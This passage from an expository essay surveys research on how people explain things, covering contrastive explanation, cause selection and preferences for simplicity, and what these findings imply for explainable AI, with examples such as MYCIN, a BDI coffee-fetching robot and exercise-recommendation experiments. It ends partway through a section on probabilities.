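# How people explain things to each other, and what that means for explaining machines

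## What does it mean to explain a machine's behaviour?

To explain a machine's behaviour is to tell a person why a system produced a certain output or took a certain action, or how the system works in general. The field of computer science that tries to automate such explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Philosophers have argued for millennia about what an explanation is, and psychologists have studied for more than fifty years how people explain each other's behaviour. The explainer gives the explanation and the explainee receives it. With machines, the explainer may be the system itself or a second program built to explain it.

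In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) describes an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The user asks how it got the number eight, and the program highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the program answers that almost every eight-legged animal in its training set, the labelled pictures it learned from, was labelled "spider".

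### A statement, a piece of reasoning, an exchange

"Explanation" can mean three things in that exchange. The sentence about eight legs and six is an explanation in the sense of a product. The word can also mean the cognitive process behind that sentence, which involves working out what caused the label and selecting the legs from all the causes. Finally, the questions and answers together form a social process, which succeeds when the user has enough information to understand the causes. Psychologists already distinguished the process from the product, and Miller argued that there are two processes, the cognitive and the social.

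Philosophers have disagreed about what counts as an explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Carl Hempel's 1948 theory held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and prior conditions. Later philosophers emphasised communication between two people, or the explainer's mental processes. A persistent counterexample to Hempel's theory is that we can deduce a storm from a falling barometer and the law that storms follow falling barometers, yet nobody thinks the barometer explains the storm. Miller therefore considers only explanations that cite causes. As with the barometer, a user may learn to predict a program's output from some regularity without knowing what produces the output.

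Miller concluded from the three senses that a tool which extracts a chain of causes from a model and displays it has performed only causal attribution, which is one part of explaining. A lay user may not understand the display. Miller thought attribution was often the easiest part, because the causes inside a computer model are formalised and open to inspection. That is hard to accept for neural networks, whose behaviour emerges from very large numbers of learned numerical settings. For these systems, finding the causes is difficult, and so is explaining them to a user. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) observed in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that the developers of such systems often do not understand how they work.

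A justification argues that a decision is a good one, and need not describe how the system reached it. Mueller and colleagues gave the example of telling users that the best physicians in the country supplied a system's knowledge. That might persuade a doctor to adopt the system while teaching the doctor nothing about its strengths or limits. XAI researchers make a related distinction between faithful explanations, which are true of the process that produced the output, and plausible ones, which convince the explainee. Miller noted that a designer who mainly wants users to trust a system might do better by choosing a less likely explanation that convinces them, although the users asked because they wanted to understand.

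### Understandable systems, and single decisions

One way to help people understand a system is to explain it after the fact. Another is to build it so that they can follow it, for instance by restricting it to a short list of rules or a simple formula. Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats explicit explanation as one of several ways to achieve it. A simple system may still need explaining to somebody who has never seen it.

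Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision or action ("why is this picture labelled a spider?"), while a global explanation describes how the system works in general. Miller's review deals mostly with local explanation, which he calls "everyday" explanation, because he argues that users lose trust when they cannot understand particular decisions they have observed. There is some evidence that the two kinds affect users differently. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments by Lamia Alam with a simulated medical diagnosis system, in which local explanations raised users' immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global ones affected their final judgements of how well they understood the system. Both results rely on users' self-reports, and people can believe they understand a system better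 than they do.

### The main formats

Designers have given machine explanations a handful of recurring forms.

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a heat map laid over it. One way to compute them is to blank out one region at a time and see whether the label changes. If covering the legs changes the label from "spider" to something else, the legs contributed to the original label. LIME, a tool from 2016, is one of the best-known methods of this kind.

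A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to give another output. For example, if the animal in the picture had had six legs, two compound eyes and a pair of wings, the system would have labelled it a beetle. The user learns how to get a different result without having to learn how the system works internally.

An explanation by similar examples shows the user other cases, such as pictures of spiders, that the program treats as close to the one in question. Choosing the cases is the hard part. Mueller and colleagues warn that examples picked at random may not help at all, because the user needs cases that show what members of a category have in common or where the category ends.

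Rules take the form "if these conditions hold, then draw this conclusion". Some systems show the rules that the program runs on. Others show rules that a second program derived afterwards to approximate a model too complicated to display, so how closely those rules match the model is a separate question.

A natural-language rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences. Early systems produced rationales by translating their own rules into English. A modern rationale may come from a neural network trained to write explanations, so it can be fluent even if the stated reasons played no part in the decision. Alam found that physicians relied a good deal on rationales when explaining diagnoses, but that written rationales did not make users of a simulated system more satisfied.

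The trace is the record of plans, actions and reasoning text that an AI agent shows its user. A language model is a neural network that learns from large quantities of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to do a task in many steps. At each step, the model writes what to do next, ordinary software carries it out (by searching the web or editing a file, for example), and the result goes back to the model for the next step. If somebody asked an agent to sort ten thousand insect photographs, its trace might contain a plan, the commands it ran, an error message and a paragraph about how to get round the error. Unlike a heat map, a trace grows while the agent works, and a user can read it before the outcome is settled. It can also be very long, and its reasoning text is output of the model, which may not be faithful.

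### From expert systems to deep learning

Machine explanation began in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. The classic example is MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. Members of the project recalled in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its first explanation feature was a debugging command, RULE, which displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. At a weekly meeting, somebody pointed out that physicians might also find the rule useful if it were in English.

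The feature grew into two commands, WHY and HOW, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in detail in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that made the question relevant. The display separated the conditions already established from the one still open. In one printed consultation, the physician's answer would help determine the broad category of the bacterium. Typing WHY again moved up one level and showed that the program sought the category in order to identify the organism. HOW showed how the program had arrived at a particular fact, including when the physician had typed it in. Both commands used the history tree, a record of every goal the program had pursued and every rule it had tried, including the rules that failed and why they failed.

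The MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation system. Never making a wrong diagnosis ranked fourteenth out of fifteen, according to a 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues. But the review also lists problems that helped keep MYCIN out of practice and that better explanations would not have solved: staff had to enter the data by hand, the wards had no terminals, and a consultation took twenty minutes.

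The explanations also had defects. One MYCIN rule was that if a patient with an infection lived in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection might be fungal. The program could display this rule but not the medical reason behind it, because nobody had entered that reason. Johanna Moore and William Swartout, two researchers on expert systems, used the term "myth of recap as explanation" for the general mistake of assuming that replaying a program's steps necessarily tells users what they want to know. In the 1980s, researchers built a second generation of systems to adapt explanations to the user's knowledge and goals, often in teaching programs. Expert systems then lost favour, and there was little new research for roughly two decades, a period Mueller and colleagues call the "Explainability Winter".

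Interest in explanation revived with machine learning. The new systems used patterns learned from data instead of rules dictated by specialists, and they worked far better but were far harder to understand. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, described explainability in its call for proposals as partly "the result of AI's success", as quoted in Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself* (2016). The agency planned a research programme on the subject in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), by the programme's manager, Gunning, lists the questions a user would want answered. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" call for local explanations. "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" are global questions, which an account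 of a single decision will hardly answer.

### Explanations for whom?

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. They said that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't. To test their claim, they reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 relevant papers, eleven cited no research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Four of the 14 papers whose methods could be evaluated had tested them with data on human behaviour.

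Miller and colleagues offered this small sample as an illustration. Their scoring also measured where a paper's ideas came from more than how good the paper was. The paper that introduced LIME scored zero for its use of social science, although it reported several experiments with people, as Miller and colleagues acknowledged. Still, the history of MYCIN fits the charge rather well, since its explanations began as a programmer's tool and may have served developers better than doctors.

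Miller's review was the constructive half of the complaint. XAI researchers, he wrote, mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, while a large literature on that very question lay unread in other departments. He surveyed more than 250 publications and drew four findings from them:

- Explanations are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened instead of another.
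- Explanations are selected: people expect one or two causes out of many, and predictable biases affect the choice.
- Causes explain better than probabilities do, even though truth and likelihood still matter.
- Explanations are social: an explainer fits them to what the explainee seems to believe already.

All four findings concern people explaining things to people. Miller thought it reasonable to start by assuming that they also hold when one party is a machine. Mueller and colleagues point out that the experiments behind such findings also have a narrow base, since many used college students and simplified problems, or schoolchildren.

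A second tradition comes from human factors, the study of how people work with complex equipment. It includes the psychologists Gary Klein, Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller, who did part of their research within DARPA's programme. *Explaining Explanation For “Explainable Ai”* (Hoffman, Klein and Mueller, 2018) reported work on a collection of "naturalistic" cases, in which people had explained computer systems outside the laboratory. *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things* (Klein, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) analysed 73 cases of explaining and arrived at separate models of local explaining, which covers why a device acted in a surprising way, and global explaining, which covers how the device works. In both, the explainer has to consider what the learner knows and find out whether the learner is satisfied. These researchers treat explanation as part of sensemaking,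 the effort to understand events that do not fit one's expectations.

It also treats people and machines as members of a team. Klein and others proposed rules for intelligent agents as team players, including that an agent should signal its status and intentions to its teammates, which it would have to do without being asked. MYCIN sometimes printed intermediate conclusions unprompted, but its builders thought of explanation mainly as a response to a request.

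Two questions remain open. Which of the formats, from heat maps to traces, would a designer who took these theories seriously choose? And do the theories favour on-demand explanation, which the user asks for and usually gets after the event, or continuous shared awareness, which means maintaining an up-to-date understanding throughout the work of what an agent is doing, why, and what comes next?

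## Why do people ask "why this rather than that"?

In *Contrastive explanation*, Miller (2021) called the contrastive nature of explanations perhaps the most important finding of his earlier review. The idea comes from philosophers who were puzzled that people accept only a few of an event's many causes as explanations, and that different people accept different ones.

A peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may point to the government's failure to store enough food. Both are right about the causes. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton suggested that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine struck India rather than other countries. Both questions are about the same famine, but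 each has a different foil, the alternative the asker has in mind, and therefore a different right answer.

Bas van Fraassen (1980) divided why-questions into three parts. The topic is the thing to explain. The contrast class is the set of alternatives under consideration, including the topic. The relevance relation determines what sort of connection to the topic counts as an answer. The asker assumes that the topic is true and that the other members of the class are false. In one of van Fraassen's stories, a guest enjoying a sunny terrace exclaims, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?", and his host takes the complaint for a real question. The host could talk about the height of the tower and the angle of the sun, or about what the builder wanted the tower for. Both answers would explain why the shadow is long rather than short, but under different relevance relations.

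### What the answer has to cite

Suppose Smith and Jones both had syphilis, but only Smith developed paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith's syphilis is a cause of his paresis, but it does not explain why he rather than Jones developed it. Lipton used cases like this to test three accounts of what a contrastive answer must contain.

On the simplest account, the explainer explains the fact and then points out that it ruled out the foil. But the fact doesn't always rule out the foil, since Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting ill. The account also doesn't allow the answer to depend on the foil. If Johnson won a race because it took place at high altitude, that may explain why he beat Christie, who runs badly there, but not why he beat Williams, another altitude specialist.

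David Lewis proposed that we should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. For example, he visited Monash University in Australia in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash had invited him. His wish to see good friends also drew him to Monash, but he had good friends at Oxford too, so that wish would also have helped cause a trip there. Lipton objected that if both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice, yet it would still pass Lewis's test, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford.

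Lipton's own proposal, the Difference Condition, is that we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, Q. He modelled it on the controlled experiment, which compares two cases that differ only in one possible cause. The Monash invitation explains why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him. Miller writes the condition with two events: c, which occurred and helped to cause the fact, and c′, which would have helped to cause the foil but did not occur. The explanation is the difference between them, which in this example is that Monash invited Lewis and Oxford did not.

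A contrastive question saves the explainer a lot of work, because the answer can leave out the causes that fact and foil share. Miller's example is a program that has labelled a picture "crow". A feature attribution might highlight the beak, feathers, wings and feet. If the user wants to know why the program didn't choose "magpie", those features don't help, because magpies have them too. The user needs to know that the bird in the picture lacks a magpie's white patches.

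Lipton admitted that he had not said exactly what makes one event the counterpart of another. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. Lipton also left open what to do when several things differ at once, as they nearly always do outside a laboratory. The Difference Condition shortens the list of causes, sometimes drastically, but if five are left, it gives the explainer no way to choose which to mention.

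### The unspoken foil

People often leave the foil out of their question. The story goes that a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. As Miller recounts, the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story to show how an answer can be true and still miss the question. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

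Listeners usually understand the intended comparison better than Sutton did, partly because they can assume it is with what is normal. Germund Hesslow, another philosopher, discussed the question of why a barn caught fire. Most people would accept the answer that somebody dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay, but nobody mentions them. Hesslow argued that people who ask the question are implicitly comparing this barn with ordinary barns, and that a cause has to pass two tests. The first is whether the other barns would also have burned if the same thing had happened in them, and the second is whether this barn would not have burned without it. The cigarette passes both tests. Oxygen fails the first, because the other barns contain it too and have not burned.

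People also tend to ask why when something surprises them, so the most likely foil is what they expected instead. A listener who knows the asker can often work out what that was. When a question is unexpected, the listener learns what the asker believed. A computer program generally has much less information to work with.

Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber's classification of explanatory questions includes "plain fact" questions, in which someone asks only why an object has a certain property. Dennis Temple went further and argued that "why P rather than Q?" is itself a plain question, about the compound fact that P happened and Q did not. Lipton replied that to explain the compound fact we would have to explain all of P and all of not-Q, which is more than the asker wants.

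He also argued that the plain question is often hopelessly vague. Asking why there is a famine often means asking how the past would have been different without one. Perhaps the rains would have come, or perhaps the government would have had full granaries. A foil makes the question definite. If we compare India with countries that suffered the same drought, we hold the drought fixed, but a difference in food reserves can still explain the famine. We also hold fixed every other similarity between the countries, including those we don't know about.

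Lipton uses the example of a car that belches thick black smoke to show what goes wrong without a foil. Suppose God gives the owner a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. This may not help the owner, because many of the causes in the deduction also make the car run normally, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. Knowing why the car is smoking rather than running normally would be far more useful.

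This shows that a foil makes many questions easier to answer, but not that every question has one. Lipton granted that people sometimes want to see that an event had to happen, which requires more than citing a difference. The weaker claim is probably enough for designing explanations. A user who is surprised by an output has a foil, the output they expected. A user who wants to know how a system works in general may not have one, and then the Difference Condition is little help to the designer.

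### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

People often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, as Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. In their experiment, a program recommends exercise for imaginary people. For example, it recommends pilates for Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A contrastive explanation compares two recommendations for Natalie as she is, saying that pilates suits her better than resistance training because it does more for flexibility. A counterfactual explanation changes a fact about Natalie. It might say that if she had wanted only to build muscle, the program would have recommended resistance training.

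The distinction is less clear when a system has only two possible outputs, because the foil can only be the other output. When a system chooses among seven exercises, its designer has to decide which of the six possible foils to address.

Miller complained that most research on "why not?" questions produced counterfactuals without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil. He also noted that, as far as he knew in 2021, nobody in explainable AI was trying to explain why a system gave one output now but a different one last time. This question compares two things that really happened. He cited a study of doctors in intensive care, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

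According to Miller, users of MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could already ask ordinary "why not?" questions about why it had not done a particular thing. He reports that in 2009 Lim and Dey showed that such questions matter to users of context-aware applications, which adapt to the user's circumstances. In the same year, Haynes and colleagues found that users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly sought information about contrast cases.

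### A robot that fetches coffee

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an algorithm for computing contrastive answers for one class of programs, belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, its goals and the plans it has adopted. Winikoff's explanations consist of beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are preferences between options. He chose these because people explain their own choices in such terms.

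The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree, a diagram of everything the agent might do to reach a goal. The leaves are actions. At some branching points the agent must carry out every branch, and at others it picks one. Winikoff's example is a robot that wants coffee and can get it in three ways:

- In the kitchen the coffee is free but bad. The robot needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's, and then has to go to the kitchen and get the coffee.
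- In the office of a colleague, Ann, the coffee is free and decent, but Ann has to be there.
- At the shop the coffee is good and costs money.

On this occasion Ann is out. The robot has money, its own card and access to a colleague's card. It takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Somebody then asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm starts from that action and works up the tree, collecting the six factors below: the goals the action served, the conditions that made it possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the preferences that decided among the remaining options. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two of the six factors remain.

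| Factor | Why it is in the full answer | With "instead of a colleague's" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wanted kitchen coffee | It is the goal that the card served | Out: either card serves it |
| A staff card was available | Kitchen coffee requires one | Out: this holds for either card |
| Ann was not in her office | This ruled out office coffee | Out: it concerns where to get coffee |
| The robot preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | It could have gone to the shop | Out: it concerns where to get coffee |
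| The robot had its own card | It could not have taken the card otherwise | Kept |
| The robot preferred its own card to a colleague's | It could have taken the colleague's | Kept |

The filter depends on where the paths to the fact and the foil diverge, which here is the choice of card. Goals and conditions above that point apply to both cards, so they cannot explain the choice between them, and the robot had already decided to get coffee from the kitchen. The algorithm also drops whatever made earlier actions possible, on the assumption that people ask about the first action they did not expect, but in this case there were no earlier actions.

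The filter allows slightly more than Lipton's condition does. The robot had its own card, but it could also have had the colleague's, as Lewis might have had invitations from both universities. So strictly speaking, only the preference made the difference.

If the user doesn't name a foil, the algorithm considers every action the robot could have started with instead, and drops a factor only if it is irrelevant to all of them. This rule is cautious, and in the coffee example it drops none of the six factors, because the robot could have begun by setting off for the shop, and an answer to "why your own card instead of going to the shop?" needs them all.

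### Shorter answers, and what people made of them

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive answers are by generating 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes. For every action in every tree, he compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for each possible foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive one stopped getting longer. This strongly supports contrastive answers for complicated agents, but the comparison assumed a known foil. The coffee robot example shows that much of the reduction in length can disappear when the foil is unknown.

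Winikoff also ran an online experiment. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue, with three scenarios for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. At the end, everybody saw both kinds of explanation for all six scenarios and chose between them. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses. He removed 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers to two sets of questions about trust.

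People favoured the shorter, contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups did not differ in how they rated the quality of their explanations, but trust was higher with contrastive ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17.

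However, neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, participants who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had read none. Winikoff suspects that explanations can do harm if they are too long or complex. His full explanations were laborious. The one for taking ingredients from a cupboard listed five reasons, including that the robot had not collected the ingredients. So contrastive answers may have done better partly because the full explanations were so clumsy. All of the systems behaved sensibly, so the experiment didn't test whether contrastive answers would help people notice a mistake.

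The pancake robot is a good example of a wrong foil. The robot has cooked one side of a pancake and flips it with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." That makes sense if the question is why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air, which was the foil the software used. But a reader is at least as likely to wonder why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, and the contrastive explanation left out the reason, which was that the first side was ready. Participants preferred the full explanation, which included that reason.

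Winikoff recommends having users state the foil themselves. One of the drone scenarios suggests that stating it in the explanation is not enough. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there instead of charging because it was not at the station. This answer is silly, because most people would want to know why the drone was not guiding the rescuer. People again preferred the full explanation, which began with the low battery.

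### Guessing the user's mistake

Buçinca and colleagues tried to predict the foil. They observed that existing methods often use the alternative that the model ranks closest to its output, which may not be the one a person would have thought of. Their program uses a second model, trained on exercises that laypeople chose without help, to predict the wrong choice people are most likely to make, which for Natalie was resistance training.

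The program then compares the two exercises on intensity, on the person's goals and on preferences such as exercising indoors or in a group. On each point it scores how well each exercise fits, multiplies the score by a weight learned from an expert's choices, and subtracts the foil's weighted score from the recommendation's. It drops the points where the difference is zero, and GPT-4, a language model, turns the rest into a few sentences. Before making a decision, and without having to ask, the user sees what "many people" would choose, what the program recommends and why the recommendation is better.

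The experiment had 628 participants, who chose the best of seven exercises for a series of imaginary people. They did five tasks alone, then fourteen with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and it was right 71.4 per cent of the time. They measured learning by the score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the first five. Participants who saw contrastive explanations with the predicted foil got 47 per cent right. Those who saw ordinary explanations, which only made the case for the recommendation, got 39 per cent, and those who had no AI got 32 per cent.

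That is a real advantage over ordinary explanations, but the final tasks came immediately after the training, so nobody knows whether it lasts. People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking also benefited more than those who scored low. It is less clear how much of the advantage came from the choice of foil. Another group saw explanations with a randomly picked foil and scored 41 per cent, and the difference from the predicted foil fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers point out that even a random exercise was usually a reasonable idea, which would not be true of a random medical treatment. Their model also predicted an average person's choice, although people's choices varied widely.

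The experiment also included something close to Winikoff's remedy. One group chose an exercise first, and if the program recommended a different one, it explained why its recommendation was better than theirs, which guaranteed the right foil. Yet these participants learned no more than those with a predicted foil (43 per cent against 47, not a significant difference), and they felt less competent and less free in their decisions. Apparently people dislike having a machine criticise choices they have already made.

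Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58 per cent of the time with both the predicted foil and ordinary explanations. The design of the experiment may partly explain this, because whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the predicted foil was an even worse one, which made the recommendation look good. But even participants who had made their own choice first followed the AI's wrong recommendations 59 per cent of the time, although this procedure had reduced overreliance in earlier research with ordinary explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive, whether or not the machine is right.

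## How do people pick a few causes out of many?

Even a simple accident has far more causes than anybody would mention. Miller reports that the psychologist Denis Hilton charted a fatal car crash from a story a few paragraphs long and found over 20 events and 30 causes. Comparing the event with a foil rules out some causes but usually leaves several. Psychologists have found that people choose among the rest in fairly regular ways.

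### What people tend to cite

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people look for the cause of an event among its unusual conditions. In 1986 Hilton and Ben Slugoski developed this into a psychological theory, the abnormal conditions model. Their example was that year's explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which required both oxygen and a faulty seal. People cite the seal because it was the unusual condition, like the cigarette in Hesslow's barn.

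Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had participants read about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". In their answers, they were more likely to change his route if they had read about the unusual one, and his departure time if they had read that he left early. When they imagined being the teenager's relatives instead, they more often changed what the teenager had done. The study measured which events people find easiest to imagine happening differently. This is not quite the same as measuring which causes they would cite, though Miller finds that the two follow similar criteria.

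According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a growing body of evidence suggests that people cite the unusual cause when an event needed all of its causes, but the normal cause when any one would have been enough. This makes practical sense. If a fire needs both a spark and dry grass, and the grass is nearly always dry, then whether a fire starts usually depends on the spark. But if either of two faults can start a fire, repairing the common one prevents more fires.

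People also tend to pick causes that somebody controlled or intended. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. Four things delayed him, including a drink at a bar and abnormal traffic. Participants overwhelmingly wished he had not stopped for the drink, the only delay he had chosen, wherever it came in the sequence. In another experiment, by Hilton and colleagues, ice on a road caused an accident. Participants rated the explanation highest when somebody had sprayed the road deliberately, lower when somebody had spilled water by mistake, and lowest when the cause was a storm.

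The evidence for recency is weaker. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram asked people to imagine being a teacher choosing exam questions. Participants chose easier questions if the students had already studied than if they had not yet begun. The researchers took this to mean that people find it easiest to imagine the latest event happening differently, so a teacher who acts last expects more of the blame. But Hilton's group found little preference for the later of two events of the same type, such as two natural events.

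People also cite violations of norms. In a similar story by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne, a man chose to do several things that delayed him, and participants were more likely to blame an inappropriate choice, such as stopping for a burger, than a visit to his parents. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) discusses a case in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist with none. Only the assistant was allowed to take one, so people tend to say that the professor caused the problem. Norms can also make people disagree about causes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) cites an experiment in which people with different moral views on abortion disagreed about what had caused a miscarriage.

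Philosophers add two criteria for choosing a cause, necessity and robustness. Lipton imagined a beetle whose wings grow long if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. He thought the temperature explained the long wings better than the mutation the beetle had, because the wings needed that temperature to grow long but would also have grown long with the other mutation. A robust cause would still have produced the effect if other conditions had been somewhat different.

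### One refusal, five answers

Suppose a bank's program gives loan applicants penalty points and refuses anyone with 40 or more. One applicant has 60 points from five factors.

| Factor | Points | Criterion that favours citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Her income is low, like that of a third of applicants | 25 | Necessity and robustness |
| She has a large credit-card balance, which she could pay off from savings | 10 | Control |
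| She missed card payments four years ago | 10 | Norms |
| Her employer moved her to a temporary contract last week | 8 | Recency |
| Her salary is in a foreign currency, which is true of one applicant in 500 | 7 | Abnormality |

Her income was the only factor necessary for the refusal. Without it she would have had 35 points and got the loan, but if any one of the other factors had been absent, she would still have had at least 50 and been refused. Income was also a robust cause, because the bank would have refused her even if any two of the other four factors had been absent.

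Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of how responsible a cause is for an outcome. It equals 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing this cause would reverse the outcome. N is 0 for the income, so its responsibility is 1. N is 2 for each of the other factors, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. In one experiment, people divided responsibility among the players in a team game. This measure predicted their judgments better than a simple test of whether each player had made the difference.

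All five answers are true, but some would mislead her. If the bank mentions only the card balance because she can change it, she may pay it off, apply again with 50 points and be refused again. Income is the most important factor, but she may have no way to raise it. If she wants to know how to get the loan, the most useful answer is probably that paying off the card, getting a permanent contract and arranging to be paid in local currency would together bring her down to 35 points.

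### Fewer causes or more?

People seem to like explanations with few causes. In an experiment by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall, participants read about Cheryl, who was tired, nauseous and gaining weight. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had mononucleosis, had a stomach virus and had stopped exercising. But one event is usually more likely than three together, so they may have preferred the pregnancy explanation only because it was more probable.

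In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) separated simplicity from probability by inventing diseases on a planet called Zorg. An alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When participants did not know how common the diseases were, 96 per cent found Tritchet's syndrome the most satisfying explanation.

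She then told 144 other participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had Tritchet's, 610 had Morad's and 620 had a Humel infection, so an alien was about ten times as likely to have both Morad's and a Humel infection as to have Tritchet's. Even so, 39 per cent chose Tritchet's. As a group, participants adjusted for the frequencies about as much as they should have, but as if they had started out thinking the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair. For example, when the pair was twice as likely, those starting odds of four to one should fall to two to one. Two thirds of participants would then choose the single disease, and 67 per cent did.

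In another experiment, participants watched the aliens being tested instead of reading totals. Some chose the single disease even though the pair was twice as likely. They later estimated that 19 per cent of aliens had the single disease, while those who chose the pair estimated 8 per cent. The true figure was just under 7 per cent. Committing to a simple explanation apparently distorted people's memory of the evidence.

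The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo also told people how many aliens had both diseases. Only 17 per cent then chose the simpler explanation, compared with 61 per cent of those who were given the same frequencies but had to work out how common the combination was. So people seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they are unsure of the probabilities.

In 2017 other psychologists found the opposite preference in everyday explanations. They took 24 answers about history, law, public health and social policy from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The more independent causes an answer cited, the higher participants tended to rate it (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers then wrote two explanations for each of six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy, and joined each pair to make a third. For all six questions, the combined explanation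 scored higher than the average of the two separate ones, but it scored significantly higher than the better one for only three questions.

Defining simplicity differently does not resolve the conflict. Lombrozo's later review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), reports that people try to minimise only the causes that are unexplained. If depression causes insomnia and poor appetite, which in turn cause tiredness and weight loss, only the depression counts. But the Reddit researchers counted causes in much the same way and still found that more causes were better.

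A more promising answer is that the tasks differed. On Zorg the diseases always produce their symptoms, so both explanations fully account for the symptoms and participants only have to decide which is true. Readers of a forum answer mostly take the causes as true and judge whether they are enough to produce the effect, and an extra mechanism helps with that. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) describes a similar trade-off, in which simple explanations are generally more probable beforehand but complex ones often account better for the data. An experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, supports the idea that the task matters. The preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects. It was modest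 when either one cause or two jointly sufficient causes could explain a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

Length may also partly explain the Reddit result. The combined explanations were about twice as long as the separate ones, and Lombrozo's review cites evidence that people overrate explanations that are long or contain irrelevant scientific jargon. The result is therefore a good reason not to cut every machine explanation down to one cause, but it is weaker evidence that more causes help users understand more.

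### Do probabilities matter?

Miller titles one of his four findings "Probabilities probably don't matter", but the two claims he makes under it are narrower. One is that a statistical generalisation is a poor explanation unless it comes with a cause. If a student asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam, hearing that most students got about 50 per cent won't satisfy her. Telling her why most of them did would be better, and telling her what she got wrong would be better still.

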